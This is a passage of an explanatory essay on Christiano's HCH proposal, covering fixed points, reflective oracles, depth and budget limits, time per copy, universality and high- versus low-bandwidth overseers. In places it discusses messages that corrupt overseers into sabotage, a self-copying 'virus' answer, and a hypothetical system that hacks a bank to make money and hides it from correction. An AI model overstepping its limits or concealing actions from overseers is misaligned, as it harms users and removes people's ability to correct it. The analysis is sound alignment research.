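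Under Christiano's post on HCH, the commenter cousin_it raised the same worry about a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning it. He also suggested a less exotic possibility, in which HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. This resembles the relay policy, since each copy defers to the one below on the assumption that the lower copy has seen the proof, though none has. Even "I don't know" can persist this way if H asks for help with every question and gives up when he hears that answer.

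Suppose, for example, that in chess position A, White's only move that doesn't lose leads to position B, and Black's only move there that doesn't lose leads back to A. H wants to know whether White can force a win. If J gives "yes" for both positions, H finds a winning move for White in A and no escape for Black in B, so he says "yes" too. If J gives "no" for both, H also says "no". The right answer is "no", because the game is a draw, but both answers satisfy the equation. H can avoid this problem by asking whether White can win within forty moves. The copies below then get questions about thirty-nine moves, thirty-eight, and so on, until the chain ends.

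*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* finds the same weakness in several AI safety proposals, including reflective equilibrium and some of Christiano's designs. Each uses a self-referential test to decide when the process is finished. Someone who revises their moral views until they no longer want to change them may stop at the wrong view, because mistakes in the setup can easily make it feel settled. J = R[J] is a test of this kind, since a J that replies V everywhere satisfies it exactly.

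Christiano's first reply is that H can go to heroic lengths to scrutinize his own reasoning. A small model gives some idea of how much scrutiny this takes. Suppose every copy makes three calls and writes the virus V if he reads V even once without recognizing it. If he recognizes it half the time, the probability p that an answer is V satisfies p = 1 − (1 − 0.5p)³, which has two solutions, p = 0 and p ≈ 0.76. If he recognizes V at least two times in three, p = 0 is the only solution. The more calls H makes, the better his checks have to be. With thirty calls, p = 0 is the only solution if he misses V at most one time in thirty. The model underestimates how good his checks must be, because it treats each reading as an independent chance to spot the problem. All the readers are the same person, so a text that gets past one of them will probably get past the others.

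If scrutiny isn't enough, Christiano would restrict H to well-founded sets of questions, partly because a fixed point can contain a powerful search that nobody planned. Suppose H wants the smaller prime factor of 8,051. He asks J the same question and repeats the reply if it is correct. If it is wrong, he answers with the next whole number, starting again from 2 after 89. The only fixed point is the correct answer, 83, because H changes any wrong reply. No copy did the search, and the tower of copies never ends. This method works for anything H can check, but it depends entirely on the check. If H asks for a proposal and repeats it only when it convinces him, the fixed points are the proposals that convince him, whether or not they are any good.

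In answer to cousin_it, Christiano accepted that HCH isn't uniquely defined when the questions aren't well-founded, even for a particular H. He wrote that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to do work to rule it out, and that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer". Specifying HCH may therefore require, in addition to H, a rule about which questions H can ask or an argument that training towards a fixed point will avoid the bad ones.

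### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles, a more formal version of a machine that can answer questions about itself, to deal with a problem in game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. If both players are programs and each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. With a reflective oracle, each program can instead ask whether some program M, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must reply 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can reply at random.

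That last rule prevents paradoxes. The oracle version of an H who reverses the reply is a program that asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs the opposite of the reply. If its probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would have to reply 1 and the program would always output 0. A probability below one half leads to the opposite contradiction, so the probability must be exactly one half. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must treat this program the same way.

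The oracle's replies jump from 0 to 1 as the probability passes p, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't directly prove that such an oracle exists. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalization of Kakutani's theorem, which allows a function to have a set of values at a point. At the jump, that set contains every mixture of 0 and 1. The proof must also cover infinitely many programs, and it can because each question has only two possible replies.

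Reflective oracles aren't unique either. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone), there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. If two drivers approach each other and only want to avoid colliding, one oracle has both keep left and another has both keep right. The oracle's replies are accurate in both cases because the drivers act on them.

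*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example even closer to the relay policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. If each cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does, any probability is consistent. Garrabrant wanted the oracle to pick the fixed point where both cooperate. He proposed giving each program a utility function and choosing an outcome that couldn't be improved for one program without making it worse for another. This rules out nothing when applied to all programs at once, because any change that raises one program's utility lowers another's. He therefore counted only the programs involved in a particular computation. The method requires someone to specify each program's utility function in advance. That is harder for HCH, because Christiano proposed HCH as a way to find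 out what a person would judge to be good.

The link between reflective oracles and people questioning themselves is older than the name HCH. *Forum Digest* (2015), jessicata's summary of early work on these oracles, lists Christiano's idea for automating philosophy, which Nisan Stiennon wrote up. In the thought experiment, a person uses a reflective oracle to ask themselves questions and get immediate answers.

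A later paper, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), describes how a reflective oracle handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must act as if the probability of a 1 were some particular number between 0.3 and 0.5. For a program that never outputs anything, that number can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The oracle therefore answers every question, even when the computation doesn't determine an answer, and someone who consults it can't tell from the reply alone whether the computation determined it.

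Wyeth and colleagues (2025) apply consistent self-reference to players who learn about each other in a long game. A player can learn the others' strategies only if his initial beliefs give those strategies some probability, which is hard to arrange when the others choose their strategies by reasoning about him. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players who hold beliefs over that class. They also prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, even for programs with more than two possible outputs. This means an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's probabilities, though nobody can say at any point how close the guesses are.

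Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply the same tool to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They prove that such agents can form consistent predictions of each other without an endless regress of "I predict that you predict". The agents' behavior approaches an equilibrium in which each acts almost optimally given its beliefs, including those about itself. Kusum reports that with a reflective oracle, the best predictor for a class of hypotheses belongs to that class. With an ordinary oracle, the best predictor needs a stronger oracle than the hypotheses do, and moving to that oracle enlarges the class, whose best predictor then needs a still stronger one.

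All this makes it hard to argue that HCH is incoherent because it refers to itself. It doesn't help with the virus, because the virus is consistent.

### Bounded reflective oracles

Demski thinks a reflective oracle is too powerful to stand for a realistic HCH, because it can give the output of any computation that finishes, however long it takes. He therefore models HCH with a bounded reflective oracle. This limits how long each program can run, just as H has a fixed time to answer, and how large a tree its calls can create. HCH is then a computation that starts with a simulation of H and calls only further simulations of H. H can also imitate any program that uses the oracle, by carrying out its steps by hand and passing each of its questions to another copy, so Demski treats HCH and the bounded oracle as interchangeable. Shimi, in *Epistemology of HCH*, suggests calling this version "Oracles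 Consulting OCO".

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why a time limit alone isn't enough. Suppose a program's running time depends on a number n in the question. The program can simulate some very long computation for n steps and, if it hasn't finished, ask the oracle about itself with 2ⁿ in place of n. Writing down a huge number takes very little time, so each call gets far more time than the one before, and eventually one can complete the simulation. The remedy is to set one limit at the start, on both running time and question length, and apply it to every later call. The oracle can give any reply beyond the limit. This leaves only finitely many questions, and the post argues that a consistent set of replies exists, although a commenter thought the proof still needed to be made rigorous.

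Even with such limits, the oracle can tell in one call whether any of about a million combinations opens a lock. Given a program that tries one combination at random, it reports whether the program's chance of success is greater than one in two million. A copy of H gets only a single answer drawn from J, so he would learn almost nothing from one such call. But he could split the combinations in half and ask about each half, and after twenty levels each copy would have one combination to try. The tree can therefore get the same answer as the oracle, using about two million copies instead of one call.

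Whether a bounded version has a unique answer depends on the kind of bound. If every program can ask about any other program under the same limit, two short programs can still ask about each other, and if H relays the question, every p is still a fixed point. If each call must instead have a smaller allowance than its caller, no question can lead back to itself and every chain of questions ends. There is then only one fixed point, provided H has a rule for what to do when the allowance runs out.

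## Limits on depth and on the number of calls

A tree with a fixed number of levels isn't circular, because each copy of H consults a tree one level shorter than his own. To define it, we need a rule B for the bottom, which gives an answer to every question without consulting anyone. B could be H working alone, or a machine that replies "I don't know" to everything. Depth-0 HCH is B itself, and each further level puts another H on top:

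HCH₀ = B

HCHₙ = R[HCHₙ₋₁]

R[J] is still the function H computes when he can consult J. In depth-2 HCH, for example, the root consults copies who consult B. Ought's *Recursive amplification*, part of a tutorial on writing programs that call language models, gives the same definition in a few lines of code. At depth 0, the model answers the question. At any greater depth, the program asks the model for sub-questions, runs itself on each with the depth reduced by one, and then shows the model the replies.

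If calls at the bottom of the tree return only "I don't know", the H who made them has to answer without help. The tree therefore behaves much like one that is a level shorter and has H working alone at the bottom.

Depth-n HCH always defines an answer. B answers every question, and if HCHₙ₋₁ gives each possible answer a definite probability, then H has a definite machine to consult, so what he writes has definite probabilities too. This argument needs no fixed-point theorem and no limit on the length of answers. It also covers the H who always adds one to the reply he gets, although he has no fixed point without such a limit. If B replies 0, depth-n HCH replies n. But the answers may never settle as the tree gets deeper.

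### When deeper trees settle on an answer

The toy policies from the previous section behave differently when we cut the tree off. In the first three rows, b is the probability that the answer at the bottom is "yes".

| What H does | Answer at depth n | As n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Relays the question and repeats the reply | "Yes" with probability b | Stays at b |
| Relays the question and reverses the reply | "Yes" with probability b if n is even, 1 − b if n is odd | Alternates, unless b = 0.5 |
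| Says "yes" outright 10% of the time, otherwise relays | "Yes" with probability 1 − (1 − b) × 0.9ⁿ | Approaches certain "yes" |
| Asks for (k − 1)! and multiplies by k, but answers 0! = 1 alone | k!, if n is greater than k | Stays at k! |

With relaying, the tree only passes the bottom's answer up to the root. In the third row, the bottom has less influence as the tree gets deeper. Even if the bottom always answers "no", the root answers "yes" 65% of the time at depth 10 and 99.5% of the time at depth 50. With factorials, the bottom determines the result until the tree is deep enough, after which it has no effect. If the bottom replies 7 to everything, the depth-5 tree gives 5! as 840, because the copy who needed 0! received 7. From depth 6 onwards, the answer is 120.

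If the answers to a question approach the same value as the tree gets deeper, whatever we put at the bottom, then that value is the unbounded tree's answer to the question. If we put any fixed point J at the bottom, H's answers one level up are R[J], which equals J, and the same holds at every depth. The common value must therefore be J's answer, so every fixed point gives the same answer to that question.

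The converse is false. Reversing the reply has exactly one fixed point, at even odds, but the cut-off trees never get closer to it. It also isn't enough for the answers to settle with one particular bottom, since relaying settles immediately on whatever answer is supplied at the bottom. A safer test is the probability that a call reaches the bottom. If this is 1%, replacing the bottom can't change the probability of any answer by more than one percentage point.

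When there are several fixed points, the answers at the bottom of the tree can determine which one it approaches as it gets deeper. The H described earlier says "yes" outright 40% of the time, and otherwise asks two copies and says "yes" only if both do. The fixed points for his probability of saying "yes" are 2/3 and 1. If the bottom always says "yes", so does every tree above it. With any other bottom, even one that says "yes" 99% of the time, the probability approaches 2/3 as the tree gets deeper.

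The same calculation applies to the answer that copies itself like a virus. In the earlier model, each copy makes three calls, has a 50% chance of recognizing the virus each time he receives it, and passes it on if he misses it even once. If no answer at the bottom contains the virus, it never appears, however deep the tree is. But if 1% of the answers at the bottom contain it, about 36% of the root's answers contain it at depth 10, and the share rises towards 76% in deeper trees. Cutting the tree off therefore helps only if the answers at the bottom are free of the virus.

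*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies language models that can hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves. It avoids having to choose a bottom by treating a model's output as undefined if any call the output depends on never returns. Under this convention, relaying and reversing both leave the question unanswered, even though reversing has a unique fixed point.

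### What extra levels make possible

The number of levels a task needs depends on how H divides it. Suppose he wants to run a program for 1,024 steps. If every copy does one step and passes the rest on, the chain is 1,024 copies long. But H can ask one copy to run the first 512 steps, then send the result to another copy to run the rest. If the copies keep halving the job this way until each copy at the bottom has one step, the tree needs only ten levels below the root, with 2,047 copies in total. So a tree with few levels can carry out a long sequence of steps, as long as each copy can put one reply into his next question.

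Halving works only if the program's whole state fits into a message. Evan Hubinger's two proofs about weak HCH, the version with only plain questions and answers, show what happens when it doesn't fit. He assumes that H can do any computation whose number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the question. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses the one-step-at-a-time chain, in which each copy passes on the entire memory. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. If the next step ends the program, the copy reports the result. Otherwise, the copy passes on a state that is one step closer to the end. This covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

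The follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, avoids putting the memory in any message. To report what the program is doing at step i, a copy asks what the program was doing at step i − 1 and what symbols were next to its current position, then works out step i from the answers. Each question contains little more than a step number and a position, which are short enough to write down even when the numbers are exponentially large. The method covers EXP, the class of all problems solvable in exponential time. But the tree needs about as many levels as the program has steps, and copies keep asking for the same facts, so a thirty-step program takes more than a billion copies, compared with about thirty in the chain.

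Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for language models with a limited context, the amount of text a model can see at once. With a fixed number of levels and no limit on running time, the models can solve only problems that need roughly one context's worth of working memory. With unlimited depth, they can solve problems that take time exponential in the size of the context. For contexts of polynomial length, these two classes of problems are PSPACE and EXP. Most theorists believe EXP is larger, but nobody had proved it when the paper appeared.

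Their experiments gave the models a finite number of iterations. One experiment trained small models to reproduce an exact solver's search of positions in Go on a 4×4 board. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive model reproduced the full search 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model that summarized its work within a single context and 1.0% for one that wrote everything out. All three learned from the solver's own searches, so the result is evidence that a model can follow a good way of dividing a problem, but not that it could find one.

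Models without such training can get worse with more levels. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested a method in which a model keeps a long text in a programming environment and calls itself on parts of it. On a simple search for a hidden phrase, DeepSeek v3.2 was right every time without calls, 85% of the time with one level, and 70% with two. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 seconds with two. On a harder task that required using nearly every entry in a data set, the model's score rose from 0% without calls to 42.1% with one level, then fell to 33.7% with two.

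The 0% is misleading because the model had found answers but hadn't written them in the required format. Wang also used only twenty questions per condition and ran each once, so the fall from 42.1% to 33.7% could be chance. The extra time is harder to dismiss, because in the logs the model kept launching new calls to check answers it already had. Wang blames the lack of a mechanism to stop it.

### Sharing a budget

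A limit on depth still lets each copy make as many calls as he has time for. If only the number of calls per copy is limited, the tree can be infinitely deep, even with one call each. A total budget limits both, as long as every call uses up some of it. Otherwise, H could pass his question and the whole budget to another copy, who could do the same, and so on forever.

A limit on the total number of calls still allows trees of different shapes. With a billion calls, H can build a chain of a billion copies below the root. If every copy makes ten calls instead, the same number of calls fills eight levels below the root and most of a ninth.

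Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that works on a task x with at most n calls to H, and treats HCH as the limit where n is unbounded. It wants a guarantee that for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of computation is enough. This requires defining what the procedure does when n is finite. A definition alone doesn't provide the guarantee, because if H reverses every reply, more calls bring him no closer to a settled answer.

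Christiano's software for HCH contains a function HCH(A, n), where A is the agent who plays H and n is the budget. The first agent might start with a billion operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation. An agent who asks a question must also give the answering agent part of his remaining budget, and the answering agent can return what he doesn't use. An agent whose budget runs out must reply immediately, but he can use the reply to ask for more and explain why he ran over. Ought describes the same scheme with a slight difference in accounting. H states the maximum a call may use, and the amount it actually used then comes off H's budget.

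Suppose the root has ten operations for 351 × 5019 and, to keep the sums simple, only messages cost anything:

| Question the root sends | Cost of the message | Handed down | Returned | Left at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 5019 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 50 × 5019 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 × 5019 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The copy working on 300 × 5019 uses one operation to ask another copy for 3 × 5019. He passes along one more operation with the question, gets it back unused, and returns three operations to his own caller. The whole tree has then used four operations, one for each call.

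If the root had given that copy no allowance, he couldn't have asked for 3 × 5019. He would have had to answer without help or reply that he needed one more operation. The root could then have asked again with a larger allowance, which would have brought the total to five operations instead of four.

H loses nothing by giving a copy too many calls if the copy returns the ones he doesn't use. But a copy whose questions lead in a circle will use up his whole allowance without returning an answer. H can limit the waste by starting with a small allowance and doubling it after each failure, so that the failed allowances add up to less than the last one. This works only if a copy who runs out of calls says so instead of guessing.

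Asking again also throws away the first copy's work. Ought considers keeping every workspace, the page on which a copy records his questions and replies, so that later copies of H can improve it. A sub-question would start with a small part of its parent's budget. If the parent later increased that budget, the system would mark the workspace for revision, and another copy would continue from the existing notes. This is only Ought's best guess, because it isn't obvious how budgets should work when no answer is ever final.

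### Ten levels of ten calls

The commenter cousin_it found it hard to form any intuition about HCH without resource limits. He asked Christiano what the hardest problem was that a ten-level tree could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions.

The number of copies is 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹, or 1,111,111,111. At one day each, they do about three million years of work. A billion of them, or 90%, are on the lowest level and can't consult anyone. Only the remaining 111,111,111 divide questions and combine answers.

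Christiano replied that it depends on the person. He guessed that such a tree could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity if messages can contain pointers. He added that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it doubted the guess because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to explain it, perhaps by describing a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, but the thread contains no answer.

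The weak point is that each person has to understand the problem and add something useful within a day. The total amount of work isn't the problem, and ten levels don't limit the tree to ten steps of reasoning, because a copy can include the answer to one question in the next. In principle, the billion people at the bottom could work one after another, each building on what the last one left.

Pointers would let a copy pass on a theory without reading it, so the root could deliver general relativity without learning it. Some copy would still have to think of describing gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and some copy would have to recognize that the idea was worth pursuing. An account of what those copies did with their days would have been the best evidence for Christiano's guess. Without one, the three million years show only that the tree has plenty of labor.

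### Whether H knows how much is left

In the definition of depth-n HCH, H doesn't know his level. Every copy follows the same function R, and only the machine he consults differs between levels. If the bottom level refuses to answer, a copy just above it may waste time carefully dividing his question and use up his calls before discovering that nobody below can help. If he had known his level, he could have used that time to work out a rough answer himself.

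Vaniver suggested that H could send each question with a number showing how far he and his copies have already subdivided the problem. Ought does something similar in a simpler scheme without a tree, in which n copies of H work on a task one after another. Each sees the task, the previous copy's partial answer, and the number of calls remaining. In Hubinger's EXP proof, the question contains the step number, so a copy who gets step 0 knows he can answer immediately.

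Every node can still be the same person if H is told how many levels he has left. "Plan the trip, with three levels left" and "plan the trip, with none left" are different questions, and one person following one set of instructions can answer them differently. But the machine no longer gives H's own answer to a plain question. If he has ten levels left and asks the machine the same question he was given, he gets the answer of someone with nine.

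If we count the number of levels left as part of the question, J = R[J] holds again and has only one solution, as it does with any allowance that shrinks at each call. A depth-limited tree is therefore an ordinary HCH in which every question includes a counter that H obeys. But part of the appeal of considered judgment was that further reflection of the same kind would change nothing, whereas here a person with ten levels left may disagree with the same person with eleven.

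A visible budget also makes it harder to avoid repeating work. Ought mentions storing H's responses and reusing them when the same question recurs. But if the question includes the exact number of operations left, two copies who need the same fact will rarely ask the same question.

The alternative is to set no limit and rely on H to stop. In an exercise in Ought's tutorial, readers let a model choose between answering and asking another sub-question, then see how deep it goes on different questions. This is closer to the original HCH, in which H's choices determine the depth. It relies on the model to judge when to stop, and the models in Wang's test lacked that judgment and kept checking answers they already had.

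Responding to Demski's proposal to model HCH with bounded reflective oracles, Christiano said he seldom thinks about the size-limited tree. In the bounded version he normally has in mind, people consult a predictor's guesses about what this same process would answer. The predictor's ability then limits how good the answers can be, and nobody has to choose a number of levels or calls.

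## How much time and information each person gets

A tree's abilities depend on who H is and how long each copy works, as well as on the number of levels and calls. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth therefore described HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, a person h and the time t each copy has to think. For example, t is 15 minutes in Ought's multiplication example and a few days in considered judgment.

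Harth thought it unclear whether there is any person h whose tree, with an hour per copy, would answer questions at a superhuman level. That depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small parts, each of which someone can do without knowing about the rest.

### Why each copy's time is short

If t had no limit, H could think for as long as he liked and would hardly need copies. Rohin Shah used a simplified version like this to discuss iterated amplification, with each round only doubling one person's thinking time. Someone who starts with a day has about ninety years after fifteen rounds. This simplification makes the method easier to reason about, but nobody can collect training examples that each take a person ninety years. A thousand hours of H's time yields 4,000 examples at fifteen minutes each, but only 125 at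 eight hours each.

A person who works on a problem for a hundred years also divides it into parts and chooses each question based on earlier answers. The main disadvantage of giving each person only a short time is therefore that the copies don't remember each other's work.

### Stopping the clock

The time H spends waiting for replies must also not count toward his limit. If it did, the copies below the root would have to finish within the root's fifteen minutes, and the copies below them even sooner. If each copy needed at least five minutes of his own to read his question and combine the replies, the tree could have only three levels. As Ought notes, this would defeat the purpose of asking anyone else. The definition of HCH avoids the problem by having the machine answer immediately.

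Real workers can't answer immediately, so an experiment has to imitate immediate answers. Ought considers three ways to do this. The simplest is to pause a worker's timer while he waits, but he can keep thinking during the pause. While the worker at the root waits for 300 × 5019, he could do the entire multiplication in his head, and if the workers below him need a week, he has a week to think. The experiment would then no longer show what people can do in fifteen minutes.

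Ought could also pause the timer and let several workers play one copy of H. The first works until he asks a question, then leaves. When the reply arrives, a second worker takes over until the next question. Nobody gets extra time to think, but anything the first worker understood but didn't write down is lost. Ought thinks this is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes, though notes take time too. Suppose H asks three questions, and reading the question he was given and the notes takes three minutes. One worker would have twelve of his fifteen minutes left after reading, while four workers sharing the fifteen minutes would have only three left between them.

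The remaining option is for H to write a simple program in advance that combines the replies. At the root of the multiplication example, the program would be "add the three numbers". H can leave as soon as he has sent his questions, without waiting or handing over. But he never sees the replies, so one that looks wrong will go unnoticed unless he thought to put a check in the program. He also can't use the first reply to decide what to ask next, as people normally do when investigating something.

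Ought prefers handing work over from one worker to another. It also suggests going further and giving each worker fifteen minutes to make a single change to the page, instead of dividing fifteen minutes among several workers. This removes the shortage of reading time, but it also changes H's task from answering a question to making one useful change to a page that other people have filled in.

### From ten seconds to several days

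An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, which limits how much a copy can take in even if he does nothing but read.

| Time per copy | Most text he can read | What else he could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 40 words | Answer a simple question from memory |
| 15 minutes | 3,600 words | Do a short calculation and check it |
| One eight-hour day | 115,000 words | Read one book, or learn a single technique |
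| Three eight-hour days | 346,000 words | Run a small experiment, or redo the work by a different method |

Christiano doesn't think his own considered judgment would be reasonable if he had only a few seconds per question, because he wouldn't have time to process the replies. Buck Shlegeris proposed testing the idea with programmers working in ten-minute turns. He thought ten-second turns would be impossible and two-week turns quite a bit easier than ten-minute ones.

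He also expected the loss from short turns to vary greatly between tasks. He guessed that building the visible part of a web application, where the next step is usually obvious, would take him less than twice as long overall in ten-minute turns. But he saw no way to translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute turns without translation tools, however many copies of himself he had. He admitted that this test was unfair, because the translation would take him a long time even without the turns.

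The doubt cousin_it raised about learning calculus in a day seems justified. A university course takes well over a hundred hours, and having a billion copies of H doesn't shorten it for any of them. Each copy could learn one rule, such as how to differentiate x², and apply it when asked. But somebody still has to recognize that a problem about a moving rocket is about rates of change, and people usually learn to do this by working through many examples.

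Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, asks how copies of a person who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this would be difficult if they could only exchange questions and answers, but possible if they shared an external memory. Knowledge would accumulate in the memory, and the copies would work on it like ants in a colony, without any of them understanding the whole. Zhu is still confused about the details. A copy working this way might be able to apply calculus without being fluent in it, but it is harder to see how the copy would invent it.

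### Is there a threshold?

Christiano tests his definition of considered judgment on a four-year-old. Given the same oracle, the child's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction. The child would also play terrible chess, while an adult with the oracle would probably play perfectly. Someone who trusts the definition has to explain why it works for adults and not for children. A much smarter version of ourselves might say that the process was fine but we weren't clever enough to use it.

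Christiano suggests that the explanation may be a threshold, which he calls universality. Extra copies don't help much below the threshold, but above it enough copies can eventually work out anything, although a less able person needs more of them. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and can use the answer if given days to do so. So the threshold, if it exists, depends on both h and t. Christiano concedes that if there is no threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will also get the wrong answers. He thinks the definition might be acceptable even then, because our considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than we are.

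Correcting errors is one way a threshold could arise. Suppose H answers a certain kind of yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and the copies' mistakes are independent. The majority of eleven copies is then right 98.8% of the time. If H is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Adding more copies therefore improves accuracy if H is right more than half the time, and reduces it if H is right less than half the time. In reality, the copies' mistakes aren't independent, so H has to find different ways of approaching the question. The example also covers only choosing between two answers, not thinking of a new one.

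### Two billion years for Fermat's Last Theorem

Zhu begins his argument for universality by claiming that every difficult insight is a chain of smaller, easier ones. He reports Christiano's view that chimpanzees aren't universal reasoners but most humans above some level of intelligence are, and refers readers to Christiano's essay *Of humans and universality thresholds*. Zhu thinks people find this hard to believe because they have poor intuitions about very long periods of thought.

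His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Zhu assumes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. He also assumes that each 20-point drop in IQ, from 180 down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. A person with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

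The multiplication is correct, but the premises need examining. Zhu justifies the starting figure of 2,000 years by saying that people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But those many people had different ideas and taught and corrected one another, while a single person might spend centuries on a wrong approach.

The figure of 100 assumes that the slower person can eventually do all of the faster person's work. To do the work of a particular year, the slower person must first understand everything the faster person understood at the start of that year. If they can't understand some idea however long they study it, no amount of extra time will let them do the work. The argument is supposed to settle whether such ideas exist.

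Two more steps take the chain to someone with an IQ of 80 and 20 trillion years, and the argument allows further steps down to a four-year-old or a chimpanzee. Since Christiano thinks chimpanzees aren't universal, one of the steps must fail, and the argument gives no reason to think it fails below an IQ of 120 rather than above it. The time one person needs to match another also depends on the subject. Shah observed that with a day per question he would do better than the person he was talking to on the culture of Berkeley and worse on the culture of Wikipedia.

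Fermat's Last Theorem is also a favorable example, because a patient person can check a proof one step at a time. Someone with unlimited time could go through every possible proof in order of length until one worked. This would take far longer than two billion years, but it shows that the theorem is within reach in principle. Political economy has no such procedure, and H may not recognize a good answer there.

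Even if the chain holds, it applies to one person who thinks without interruption and keeps their memory throughout. The tree would instead divide two billion years of thinking among about 730 billion copies, each working for 24 hours. If every copy makes ten calls, the tree reaches that number of copies by the twelfth level below the root.

Zhu calls a reasoner universal if it could run any computer program by reflecting for long enough. H's tree can do this by passing the program's state from copy to copy, but someone has to know which program to run. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem by asking how agents who understood arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced technique for training neural networks. Christiano considered this an empirical disagreement that experiments might resolve.

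He later put the question more precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*, which asks whether there are kinds of reasoning that work but that humans fundamentally can't understand. The paper defines a system as "ascription universal" if, roughly, it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. To meet this standard, H's tree has to know at least as much as any simpler system it might need to judge, but it doesn't have to discover everything. Christiano believes that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets it.

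### How much should a copy see?

Longer turns and longer messages should help H understand his question, but they also make it easier for a message to corrupt him. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. A vote among ten copies doesn't help, since they are all the same person.

William Saunders, who later worked on Ought's experiments, distinguished two kinds of H, high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and reads as much of the material as he can. A low-bandwidth overseer responds only to messages from a fixed, finite set. This overseer can pass on pointers to longer material but never opens them.

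Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders translated these numbers into more familiar units:

| Kind of message | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any sequence of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
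| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The lower number is based on how many messages people could test. Christiano imagined ten people who each test a new message every thirty seconds, together testing about two million a year. He thought they would find dangerous messages at least ten times as often, and perhaps a thousand times as often, by looking for them as by choosing messages at random. A few years of this work could therefore be as effective as testing 100 million random messages, and he would be surprised if the testers found an attack on a careful person.

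This helps only if H can divide a complicated question into simpler ones. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that H would come up with Q if he chose a question at random. Half the time, H makes this choice by picking a random question and then one of its sub-questions. If every question has N sub-questions, each parent question Q adds at least μ(Q)/(2N) to the probability of each of its sub-questions. A sub-question with 2N equally likely parents is therefore at least as probable as any one of them, and so no more complex.

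With N = 16, that means 32 parents, so the sub-question has to hide about five bits about where it came from. "When did this event happen?" does this because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected to find a better one. Even then, he would need the simplest questions to be simpler than the simplest attack.

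### What small messages leave out

A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only finitely many different messages, so someone could write down his response to each and replace him with a lookup table. Writing a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 400 working years at thirty seconds per entry. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. Saunders also notes that a table, unlike a person, can't handle a message with a typing error unless someone has added the misspelled version.

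Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often commented on Christiano's proposals, thought too much would be lost. A bilingual person can translate a sentence when they see all of it, but they can't explain most of what they know, and much of it is useless if they see only two words at a time. Dai argued that understanding a request is similar. People often miss that a sentence is ambiguous unless they know the language and the speaker well, so a tree of low-bandwidth overseers would take requests too literally without realizing it. If he asked such a system to make him money, it might hack into his bank because it didn't know this was against his morals.

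Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and easy enough to avoid that a competent system probably would. He mainly wants to prevent a system from hiding the hacking so that nobody can correct it. He accepts the loss of the ability to translate. A tree without it can consult a dictionary or an expert, and he hopes that the overseers' simple responses contain enough good sense to use such sources well.

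Dai saw the same dilemma there. If the system learns from an outside expert through long conversations, the conversations might corrupt the expert, and if it learns through short ones, it misses what the expert can't put into words. He also doubted that the tree would then have any advantage over training a model directly on the outside sources. Christiano acknowledged that using outside sources involves a trade-off between benefits and risks, but thought it at least separated this problem from the problem of training the system.

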